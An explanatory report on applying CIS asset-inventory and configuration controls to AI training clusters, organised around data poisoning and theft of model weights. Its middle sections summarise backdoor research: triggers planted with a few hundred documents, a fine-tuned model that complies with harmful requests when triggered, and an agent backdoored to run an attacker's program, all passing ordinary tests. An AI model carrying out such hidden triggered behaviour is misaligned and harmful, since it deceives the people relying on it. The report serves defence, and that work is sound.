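# Applying CIS asset inventory and secure configuration controls to AI training environments

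## Training environments, the two attacks and the CIS Controls

The CIS Critical Security Controls are a prioritised list of measures for protecting an organisation's computers, software and data. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes them, and volunteers from business, government and universities help to write them. Much of the list is based on the old advice to know what you have and to set it up so that attackers have little to exploit. Both parts of this advice apply to an AI training environment, meaning the servers, storage, networks, software and accounts that a developer uses to prepare data and train a model. But a training environment also contains things that an ordinary office network does not, most importantly a vast body of text from outside sources and a file of learned numbers that amounts to the model itself. An attacker can change how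 the model behaves by tampering with the text, or steal the model by copying the file.

A hypothetical company is training a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These numbers, together called the model weights, take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The company owns 64 servers, each with eight GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic of training). Its data come from 12 outside sources, including web crawls, public archives and licensed collections, and total 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is about 1.4 billion documents, far more than any staff could look through.

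These figures are close to real ones. Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, describes in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) 63 servers with 504 GPUs on which the developer Upstage trained a 102-billion-parameter model. Apertus, an open model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, has a 70-billion-parameter version, the same size as the example model, but its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the main run used around 6 million GPU-hours. For the example's 1.4 trillion tokens, that scales down to about 560,000 GPU-hours, or about 46 days on the company's 512 GPUs.

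### From raw data to finished weights

A training run begins with collecting data. Staff download archives, receive transfers from licensors and fetch web pages with a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves what it finds. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes this stage for Apertus. Most of its data arrived by download or direct transfer, but people on the project also launched large crawls from inside the supercomputing centre, for instance to check whether site owners had opted out of crawling. The traffic was so heavy that it set off alarms at outside internet providers, who thought it looked like a denial-of-service attack. The crawling was legitimate work, but the centre lacked the explicit policy it needed for it. The centre tightened its procedures and monitoring afterwards.

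Software then filters the text and converts it into tokens. For Apertus, conversion took about 60 server-hours in its best configuration and produced 63 TB of data in roughly 2,800 large files. At the same ratio, the example company's tokens would fill about 6 TB. Preparation often happens on different machines from training. The Swiss centre used an auxiliary cluster with older GPUs and ordinary processors. The text therefore passes through at least two sets of servers and exists both as raw text and as files of numbers that people can't read directly.

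The training code comes from a repository, which records every change to it. The Apertus team altered a copy of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, and ran it in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it depends on. They built those containers on ready-made ones from NVIDIA. Coles and colleagues list nine layers of software and equipment, from the model's own code down to the network and file system. They also had to change some of the lower layers, and once patched the GPU driver to work around a fault in the operating system's kernel.

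Next, a program called a scheduler assigns servers to the job. The servers read tokens from storage, compute how the weights should change, and exchange results many thousands of times. The cluster that Lablup describes has three physically separate networks, one each for this exchange, storage traffic and administrators' traffic. Hardware fails often enough (17 recorded failures there in 55 days) that a run must save its progress. Each save, called a checkpoint, contains the weights and the other values that training needs to resume. Lablup's engineers counted 523 checkpoint saves in those 55 days, at about 1.3 TB each. Storage use rose by some 510 TB, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. Each checkpoint took up nearly 13 bytes per parameter. At that rate, one of the example company's checkpoints would be around 0.9 TB, compared with 140 GB for the finished weights alone.

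After this main stage, known as pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. Fine-tuning involves more people and more outside material. For Apertus, volunteers labelled samples through a web application on the same infrastructure that held the datasets, and the team then labelled the rest with a classifier based on Qwen3-32B, another developer's model. Some projects add reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training rewards the better ones. Coles and colleagues point out that this requires running several instances of the model at once, each of which needs the weights. The finished weights file goes to evaluation and then to wherever the company serves its model.

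The example company therefore has more to protect than 64 servers. It also has machines for data preparation, shared storage, a code repository, a registry of container images, a scheduler, network switches and the laptops from which researchers log in. It has accounts for researchers and administrators, and service accounts for automated jobs. Outsiders may hold some of these accounts. Five organisations operated the cluster in Lablup's report, with separate firms responsible for cloud operations, model development, scheduling software, hardware and storage.

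### Data poisoning and weight theft

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker can change files in the company's storage, or publish text on a web page and wait for a crawler to collect it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) includes both routes and warns that poisoning need not be sophisticated and that its effects are hard to detect. The result may be a general slant in what the model writes, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. In security terms, poisoning is an attack on integrity, since the files are all in place but some of their contents are wrong.

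Weight theft is an attack on confidentiality. The thief exfiltrates the weights, copying them out of the environment without permission, and then needs only suitable code and hardware to run the model. The thief doesn't need the training data, the cluster or the 560,000 GPU-hours used to produce it. The filters and monitoring on the company's own service don't cover the stolen copy, and the original weights stay in place, so no missing file reveals the theft. The weights are also small, at 140 GB in an environment whose checkpoints may total hundreds of terabytes. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as useful to a thief as the final file.

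An asset inventory helps more against theft of the weights than against data poisoning. A thief has to reach a machine, disk or account that holds the weights, and the company can list and secure all of those. Someone who poisons a public web page never touches the company's systems, so even a complete list of servers will not reveal the attacker. A record of where the data came from at least gives the company something to check.

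### The Controls and their Safeguards

CIS (2025) divides the current version of the list, 8.1.2, into 18 Controls, and each Control into numbered measures called Safeguards. CIS's online Navigator counts 153 Safeguards. CIS sorts them into three cumulative Implementation Groups (IGs), and each organisation judges for itself which group it belongs to. IG1 has 56 Safeguards, which CIS intends to stop general, untargeted attacks. It is for small and medium-sized organisations with little security expertise and data of low sensitivity. IG2 raises the number to 130 and is for organisations with dedicated IT staff and sensitive client information. IG3 contains all 153 and is for organisations with specialist security staff. CIS intends its additional Safeguards to counter targeted attacks by sophisticated adversaries.

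The example company might place itself in IG1 or IG2 based on its headcount. However, it belongs in IG3 because it holds model weights, and anyone who steals them will have targeted the company deliberately.

Control 1 covers enterprise assets, CIS's term for devices that can store or process data. The organisation lists these devices, looks for any it has missed and deals with any that are unauthorised. Control 2 does the same for software and adds allowlists, which let only approved programs, libraries and scripts run. Control 3 covers data protection, including a data inventory. Control 4 covers secure configuration. The organisation replaces manufacturers' default settings, which favour ease of use, with an approved baseline and keeps machines to it. The table lists the Safeguards from these four Controls that are most relevant to training. Each Safeguard's tier is the lowest group that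 includes it.

| Safeguard | Requirement | Tier | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | List all devices, with owner, addresses and approval status | IG1 | Six months |
| 1.2 | Remove, block or quarantine unauthorised devices | IG1 | Weekly |
| 1.3 | Scan the network actively for devices | IG2 | Daily |
| 1.4 | Update the list from logs of assigned network addresses | IG2 | Weekly |
| 1.5 | Detect devices passively from their traffic | IG3 | Weekly |
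| 2.1 | List installed software, with publisher, date and purpose | IG1 | Six months |
| 2.2 | Authorise only supported software, or document an exception | IG1 | Monthly |
| 2.3 | Remove unauthorised software, or document an exception | IG1 | Monthly |
| 2.4 | Automate the software inventory where possible | IG2 | None given |
| 2.5 | Allow only authorised software to run | IG2 | Six months |
| 2.6 | Allow only authorised libraries to load | IG2 | Six months |
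| 2.7 | Allow only authorised scripts to run | IG3 | Six months |
| 3.2 | Keep a data inventory, covering at least sensitive data | IG1 | Yearly |
| 3.3 | Limit access to data by need to know | IG1 | None given |
| 3.8 | Document data flows, including those to service providers | IG2 | Yearly |
| 3.12 | Separate processing and storage by sensitivity | IG2 | None given |
| 3.13 | Use an automated tool to find sensitive data and update the inventory | IG3 | None given |
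| 3.14 | Log access to sensitive data, including changes and disposal | IG3 | None given |
| 4.1 | Document a secure configuration process for devices and software | IG1 | Yearly |
| 4.2 | Do the same for network devices | IG1 | Yearly |
| 4.4 | Run a firewall on servers | IG1 | None given |
| 4.6 | Manage systems securely, e.g. through version-controlled configuration | IG1 | None given |
| 4.7 | Disable or otherwise manage default accounts | IG1 | None given |
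| 4.8 | Remove or disable unneeded services | IG2 | None given |
| 4.9 | Use trusted servers for looking up internet names | IG2 | None given |

CIS's word for the six-month entries is "bi-annually", which its glossary defines as every six months and after any significant change, such as a hardware upgrade. Safeguards 3.8, 4.1 and 4.2 call for a review every year and after any significant change.

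### Where the text fits training poorly

The first of the four Controls is the easiest to apply to training environments. A GPU server has an owner, a hardware address and a name like any other server, and CIS's definition of a server includes even short-lived containers. The Control also requires the inventory to cover equipment that regularly connects to the network but belongs to someone else, which is useful where vendors bring their own. But training environments can change quickly. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes work on the successor model during which the reservation grew from about 150 to 600 servers and the operators upgraded both the operating system and the GPU driver. Read with the glossary, the Safeguard would require a new review at each such change. A company that followed only the six-month interval could finish the example's 46-day run between two reviews.

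Software is harder to inventory. Safeguard 2.1 covers "licensed software installed on enterprise assets", and its fields (publisher, install date, number of licenses) suit a product that was bought and installed. Such records are useful even in a training cluster. On the cluster in Lablup's report, GPU licences lapsed after a hardware replacement and kept servers out of the pool, so automatic restarts failed for hours. But an altered copy of Megatron-LM, or a driver that the computing centre has patched itself, has no obvious publisher. The Swiss centre also let its users bring their own containers, and much of the software in them would never pass through an installer. Safeguard 16.4, which is outside the first four Controls and starts at IG2, is a closer fit. Under it, an organisation keeps a "bill of materials" of the third-party components in the software it develops and checks it at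 least monthly.

Model weights have no obvious place in either list. They are not a device. CIS's general definition of software is data and instructions that direct a computer in a specific task, which might cover weights, but Control 2 refers to programs, libraries and scripts, and a checkpoint is none of these. An administrator could fully comply with 2.1 without knowing how many copies of the weights exist.

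That leaves the data inventory, which should include all 12 sources from IG1 upwards if CIS's definition of sensitive data is read widely. CIS defines sensitive data as data that "must be kept private, accurate, reliable, and available". Weights are plainly private, but public web text is not, so someone who thinks data must meet all four conditions could leave it out. The next sentence of the definition, about harm from unauthorised release or destruction, does not mention alteration either. The wider reading, which does not require all four conditions, is better because the same Control asks organisations to rate their data by the effect of its loss or corruption, and corrupted training data can damage the one product the company makes.

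CIS specifies which fields an inventory should record for devices and software, but not for data. A company could therefore comply with a single line reading "web text, 6 TB", with no source, collection date or cryptographic hash (a short value, computed from a file, that changes if the file changes). The Controls also have no category for a web data source as such. Control 15 requires a list of service providers, which would include a firm that licenses text to the company but not the owner of a crawled page, who has probably never heard of the company.

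Control 4 fits the servers well, though not all of it applies. Four of its 12 Safeguards (4.5 and 4.10 to 4.12) concern laptops and phones, so they matter for researchers' own machines but hardly for a GPU server. Training also requires some departures from standard settings. Coles and colleagues found that a default Linux memory feature consistently slowed Apertus down, and gave users a way to switch it off. CIS allows such deviations as long as the organisation documents each one and the reason for it.

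### What CIS has published for AI

CIS has begun to close some of these gaps. On April 20, 2026, it released three companion guides with the security firms Astrix and Cequence, one each for large language models, AI agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools and data. CIS says the guides reflect "how AI is actually deployed in modern enterprises" (CIS, 2026).

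The first of the three has the strongest claim to cover training. In presenting its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), CIS acknowledges that it wrote the Controls before generative AI became an enterprise platform. It says the guide covers the full lifecycle, starting with training and fine-tuning, and lists the provenance of models and datasets as needing explicit controls. However, most of the risks it singles out arise later, when people use a model: malicious instructions hidden in its input, poisoned documents in a collection that it searches, tools with excessive permissions, and unannounced updates by a provider. The summary in CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* has a similar balance. CIS advises organisations to treat models like software artifacts, with registries, fixed versions, integrity checks and retirement policies,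 which suits checkpoints very well. It mentions GPU clusters as a place to host a model.

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (CIS, 2026) covers systems that plan and act with tools, and the MCP guide covers the connections between such systems and company data. Neither subject has much to do with a pre-training run. CIS describes the partnership behind the guides as focused on AI "as it operates in real production environments". On July 27, CIS (2026) followed the guides with a spreadsheet workbook for tracking the Controls across language models, agents and MCP components. Its three domains are asset visibility and governance, software and supply chain, and data protection across the AI lifecycle. All three could cover training, but the workbook's stated purpose is to help organisations secure their use of AI.

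Astrix was the principal author of the first two guides, and its field chief technology officer, Jonathan Sander, advises readers to start with Controls 1 and 2. In *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, Sander (2026) recommends an inventory of models, agents, MCP clients and servers, and the credentials that connect them. That inventory would include the example company's finished model but none of its 12 data sources.

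Applying the Controls to a training environment therefore requires some interpretation. *Applying CIS Controls to AI Workflows* (Ventura, 2026) makes the same point about security frameworks in general: established frameworks do not focus on AI, AI-specific ones assume that ordinary security is already in place, and it is hard to translate between the two. For a training environment, it is sensible to read the inventory Safeguards broadly, so that the company must list each data source, container image and checkpoint, whichever Control supplies the wording. This is an interpretation of version 8.1.2, and an auditor working from the text alone could not insist on it.

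## How poisoned data gets in and how weights get out

A company that reads the inventory Safeguards broadly will end up with long lists. Which entries deserve the most attention depends on how an attacker would reach the data or the weights. An attacker can poison training in four ways: by planting content at a public source, changing data on its way to the company's storage, altering files inside the environment, or tampering with the code or existing models that training builds on. Weights can leave through stolen credentials, exploited servers, forgotten copies, insiders and physical access.

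### Where poison can enter

Most web content never reaches a training set, which is an obstacle for an attacker who plants content at a public source. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much would get through if someone posted comments on other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted text in saved copies of the pages, so that nothing went onto the live web. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for format, language and quality. Multiplied together, these figures imply that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of pages.

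At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting. They assume every comment section is open to the attacker, so the real number may be higher. They also tested online advertisements and found no threat, because the text that crawlers keep doesn't include the adverts' content.

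Some website owners already feed bad content to crawlers as a protest against AI training. Their tools serve endless generated pages, or plausible text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such tools. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and one page had reached FineWeb, a public dataset for pre-training. In the study's test of a public filtering pipeline, code from one of the tools passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, although 66.5% of the tool's samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. The company therefore can't assume that its filters will remove text just because it is wrong, although one page in FineWeb is a tiny amount and errors of this kind don't amount to a backdoor.

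Data can also change between the source and the company's storage. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages behind them may have a new owner by the time the company downloads them. An intruder on a licensor's server could replace an archive before the transfer. In both cases, the company may have reviewed the data while it was still good and then trained on a bad version.

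An attacker inside the environment, whether an intruder or a member of staff, needs write access to storage. The token files are a convenient target because reviewers will probably have looked only at the raw text. Fine-tuning data are also exposed because many people may have legitimate reasons to edit them, including volunteers like those who labelled samples for Apertus.

Finally, the attacker can tamper with the software or models used to process the data instead of the stored data. Modified training code or a compromised software package could insert extra text while the servers load the data, and every stored file would still match its hash. The example company trains its main model from scratch, so it needs no starting model, but it may still use someone else's model to filter or label data. A company that only fine-tunes is more exposed to a tampered model, because it inherits whatever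 its starting model has learned.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, often 0.1%. For the example company, that would be 1.4 million documents of average length. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

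The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions, and they trained every version three times.

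The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, with and without the trigger. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

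The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic researchers carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In Anthropic's published charts, the effect appears in the two largest models after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents and then grows quickly, so the threshold in this set-up may not be far above 100.

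The example company also trains on 20 tokens per parameter, but its model is more than five times as large as the largest in the study. If the result held at that size, 250 poisoned documents of the same average length (1,680 tokens) would make up 420,000 of the 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 1.8 MB of the 6 TB of token files.

Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When they continued with clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures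 and drew no general rule. Further clean training may therefore help, but it is not known how much would be enough.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned only on clean data. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and one dishonest contractor might be able to supply enough poisoned examples without planting any on the web.

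### How far the result extends

Gibberish and language switching are easy behaviours to plant. The pre-training experiments also stopped before the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they don't show whether the backdoors would have survived it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that the main obstacle for attackers has been getting their documents into a dataset, more than the exact number they need.

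Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program when the user's request contained a certain kind of file path. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figures for the smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. The poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on clean inputs, so ordinary tests would again have missed the backdoor. A company that downloaded such a pretrained model and carefully fine-tuned it on clean data could still end up with the backdoor.

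Much smaller amounts of poison did little. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues saw no effect in any of five runs. With 2,500, one run of the largest model produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, the rate was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. These results don't clearly show a constant threshold. However, each result above zero comes from a single run with a rare string as the trigger, and three repeats of the largest model with 0.1% poisoned data and that trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

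The two studies also used documents of very different lengths. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents average about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. The gap between the results is therefore smaller in tokens than in documents. Even so, an attacker probably needs more poison to make a model perform a complicated action than to make it produce gibberish.

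Findings on model size are less consistent. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, even after clean fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one brand over a rival and found something closer to the opposite. The bias appeared in models of all sizes, but clean fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies planted such different behaviours that neither result settles what would happen at 70 billion parameters.

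For general damage to a model, the poisoned share does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, and the exponent varied with model size and stage of training. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies did. This damage is also easier to notice, because it shows up on ordinary text.

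Adding clean data is not a dependable defence against poisoning in fine-tuning, either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. Poisoned examples alone produced the planted trait in 0% of responses. Adding clean examples written by the original model raised the rate to a peak of between 88% and 98%.

For the example company, the plausible amount of poisoned data ranges from a couple of megabytes to around 0.1% of the total. If its 12 sources were equal in size and an attacker got the full 0.1% in through one of them, about 1.2% of that source would be poisoned, and a reviewer reading a few hundred random documents from it would probably find some. At the low end, sampling would not find 250 poisoned documents among 1.4 billion. To defend against small amounts, the company has to control who can add or change data, and keep records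 that let it trace and remove a source later.

### RAND's analysis of weight theft

Data poisoning research consists largely of experiments, while the evidence on weight theft comes mostly from expert judgement and from break-ins at other kinds of organisation. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. For each one, it looked for evidence that someone had used the method against a real system, though for newer or more secret methods it sometimes relied on what experts said.

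The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- AI-specific attacks
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion

In some AI-specific attacks, the attacker imitates a model by sending it many queries after release. These attacks are a problem for whoever runs the public service, and securing the training servers does not prevent them.

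RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and scores how likely each class is to succeed with each vector. The scores assume a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. Eight of the vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. A protective measure usually first appears at the lowest level where the attackers could realistically use the method it guards against. The table lists a few of the measures most relevant to inventory and configuration.

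| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access limits and logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, visibility of all network devices, configuration monitoring |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage, software inventory, frequent checks of machines against an approved baseline |
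| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, strict application allowlists |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, tight limits on suppliers |

The levels are cumulative, like CIS's Implementation Groups, but the two scales don't correspond. For instance, CIS introduces software allowlists at IG2, while RAND lists strict allowlisting only at SL4. The example company's IG3 status therefore doesn't mean it has reached SL3. If it is worried about its own staff, it should aim for at least SL3, because RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the threats SL2 covers.

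RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) drafts requirements for that level as additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The draft would keep weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and quarantine incoming data until software and human reviewers had screened it for poison.

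RAND's experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The benchmarks are best read as informed estimates of what each level takes. RAND also expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, but the example company's weights take up only 140 GB and would fit on a memory stick.

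### Leaks and thefts that have happened

The best-known leaks of model weights came from copies shared with outsiders, not from a break-in at a training cluster. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

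In both cases the developer chose to share the weights, then lost control of a copy on someone else's machines. A complete inventory of its own servers would not have prevented that, but a record of every outside recipient would at least have narrowed down where to look, and might have made the developer think harder about how widely to share the weights.

A company can also lose track of internal copies of its weights. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a separate attack vector and says one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A long training run produces many checkpoints, and researchers may copy some to other servers for testing. The company can't protect or delete those copies if it forgets about them.

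Insiders have taken AI secrets too. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The material concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its computing clusters, not model weights. According to prosecutors, Ding copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He had legitimate access to the material, so a list of approved users would have included him. Restrictions on uploads from the laptop could have hindered him. 140 GB of weights is too much to copy through a notes application, but an administrator with direct access to the files could copy them without one.

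Most of RAND's examples of stolen credentials and exploited servers come from outside AI. In one that combines the two, attackers broke into LastPass, a company that makes a password manager. They first exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. They then captured the employee's password with software that recorded keystrokes, and used it to reach sensitive company data. Personal computers are easy to miss in an inventory, although Safeguard 1.1 covers those that regularly connect to the network.

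Companies also leak credentials by accident. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 in every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password or access key. In a training environment, the secret might belong to a service account that can read every checkpoint. Requiring a physical security key at login protects researchers' accounts against most phishing. But an automated job can't press the button on a key, so its account needs narrower permissions instead.

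Attackers can sometimes get in without a password by exploiting a flaw in a server or training service that administrators have left open to the network. Installing updates and removing unneeded services closes many of these openings, but does less against flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Earlier RAND research put the median time between an attacker finding such a flaw and an outsider detecting it at five years. The company can limit the damage by separating its systems so that one compromised server doesn't lead directly to the weights.

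Attackers may also use one break-in for both theft and tampering. In Operation Aurora, a phishing campaign gave attackers access to trade secrets at Google and other American companies, and press reports at the time said the intruders could have altered source code. Someone with the same access to a training environment could both copy a checkpoint and change the training code.

Seven of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access. These seven range from planting a small device to a military takeover. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. A more ordinary worry for the example company is that a supplier's engineer takes away a failed disk with a checkpoint still on it. Encryption makes the checkpoint unreadable without the key, provided the key isn't also stored on the disk.

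None of the AI cases here involved an outsider breaking into a training cluster and stealing the weights. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The confirmed cases are a good reason to start with outside recipients, spare copies and staff access, but the company can learn little from them about what a capable state would do.

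### Which controls could close each route

In the table, "inventory" means the lists of devices, software and data under Controls 1 to 3, including the data's hashes and sources. "Configuration" means approved settings, allowlists and access limits. "In part" means the measure makes the attack harder but leaves an obvious way through.

| Route | Control that could close it | How it helps | What stays open |
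|---|---|---|---|
| Poison planted at a public source | Neither | Source records help with removal afterwards | Harmful text from a source the company has approved |
| Data changed before they reach storage | Inventory | Comparing hashes reveals a changed file | Changes made before anyone recorded a hash |
| Data altered inside the environment | Both | Few accounts can write, and hashes reveal changes | Someone who can change both the data and the recorded hashes |
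| Tampered starting model or training code | Both, in part | Only listed and approved versions run | A backdoor already in the approved version |
| Stolen credentials | Configuration, in part | Strong logins and narrow permissions limit what a thief can reach | An attacker who takes over an authorised session |
| Exploited servers | Both, in part | Listed software gets updates, and unneeded services are off | Flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about |
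| Forgotten copies of the weights | Inventory | The company can find copies, then delete or protect them | Copies held by customers, partners or researchers elsewhere |
| Insiders | Configuration, in part | Fewer people can read or export the weights | People whose work requires that access |
| Physical access | Both, in part | Encryption protects removed disks, and device checks can reveal added equipment | Entry to the building, and tampering with running machines |

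## Listing the machines, storage and copies of the weights

Of the theft routes above, an inventory helps most against forgotten copies of the weights. To find the copies, the company first needs to know every machine and storage location that could hold one. Its own 64 servers are easy to list because someone ordered and installed them. But suppose it also rents cloud servers by the hour to filter text and evaluate checkpoints. A researcher can start and delete one of these on the same day, but the storage bucket it wrote to (a named container for files in a cloud account) stays until someone remembers to remove it.

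### Reconciling the lists

CIS says there is "rarely a single source of truth" for devices and advises combining several, such as cloud portals, login records, network logs and purchase orders. A training environment also has the job scheduler and the cluster manager (the software that installs and monitors the servers) to draw on, though each source misses different devices.

| Source | What it lists | What it can miss |
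|---|---|---|
| Cloud account listings | Running and paused servers, disks and storage | Accounts the security team has never heard of |
| Job scheduler | Servers that accept jobs, and who ran what | Servers that staff started by hand |
| Cluster manager | Owned servers and their system images | Rented servers and vendors' equipment |
| Network discovery | Anything that answers or sends traffic | Paused machines, and machines on other networks |
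| Storage listings | Buckets, shared file systems, snapshots and backups | Links that let outsiders in |
| Access logs | Accounts that read or wrote files | Storage with logging switched off, or that nobody has used |
| Purchase records | Hardware orders, cloud bills, expense claims | Free trials and borrowed machines |

To merge these lists, the company needs an identifier for each machine that is the same in every list. A serial number or hardware address works for owned servers, and the cloud provider's ID works for rented ones. Machine names and network addresses are less reliable because staff and cloud providers reuse them.

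Comparing the lists is useful mainly for the mismatches it reveals. For example, the cloud listing might show 31 rented servers when the scheduler shows only 27. Of the four missing from the scheduler, two belong to the evaluation team, which starts its servers by hand, one has been paused since a project ended in the spring, and nobody recognises the last. The paused server is easy to overlook because it doesn't respond to network scans, but its disk may still hold a checkpoint. The provider still charges for that disk, so the cloud bill is a good place to look for it.

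According to IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), possible attackers have been scanning the internet to list language models that answer without a login. They ask each one a harmless question, such as how many states the United States has, and identify the model from its answer. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which AI software answers requests, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. The count doesn't show how many of them led to anything valuable, but a security researcher quoted in 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* says some exposed tools can give away training datasets as well as models. The company should therefore scan its own addresses from outside as well as from within.

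### What each record needs

CIS requires fields that identify a device and its owner. For training, the most important fields are ones CIS doesn't require, which record what is on the disk, who can reach the device from outside, and when it should be removed. The table gives example entries for a rented server and a storage bucket.

| Field | Rented evaluation server | Checkpoint bucket |
|---|---|---|
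| Identifier | Provider's server ID | Cloud account and bucket name |
| Owner | A named researcher, with a deputy | The head of pre-training, with a deputy |
| Purpose | Evaluate one checkpoint | Restart the main run after a failure |
| Data held | Weights only, 140 GB | Full checkpoints, about 0.9 TB each |
| Read access | Evaluation service account | Training job and four administrators |
| Write access | None to the original weights | Training job only |
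| Network exposure | Internal network only | No public access, no sharing links |
| Expiry date | 12 hours after creation | 30 days after the run ends |

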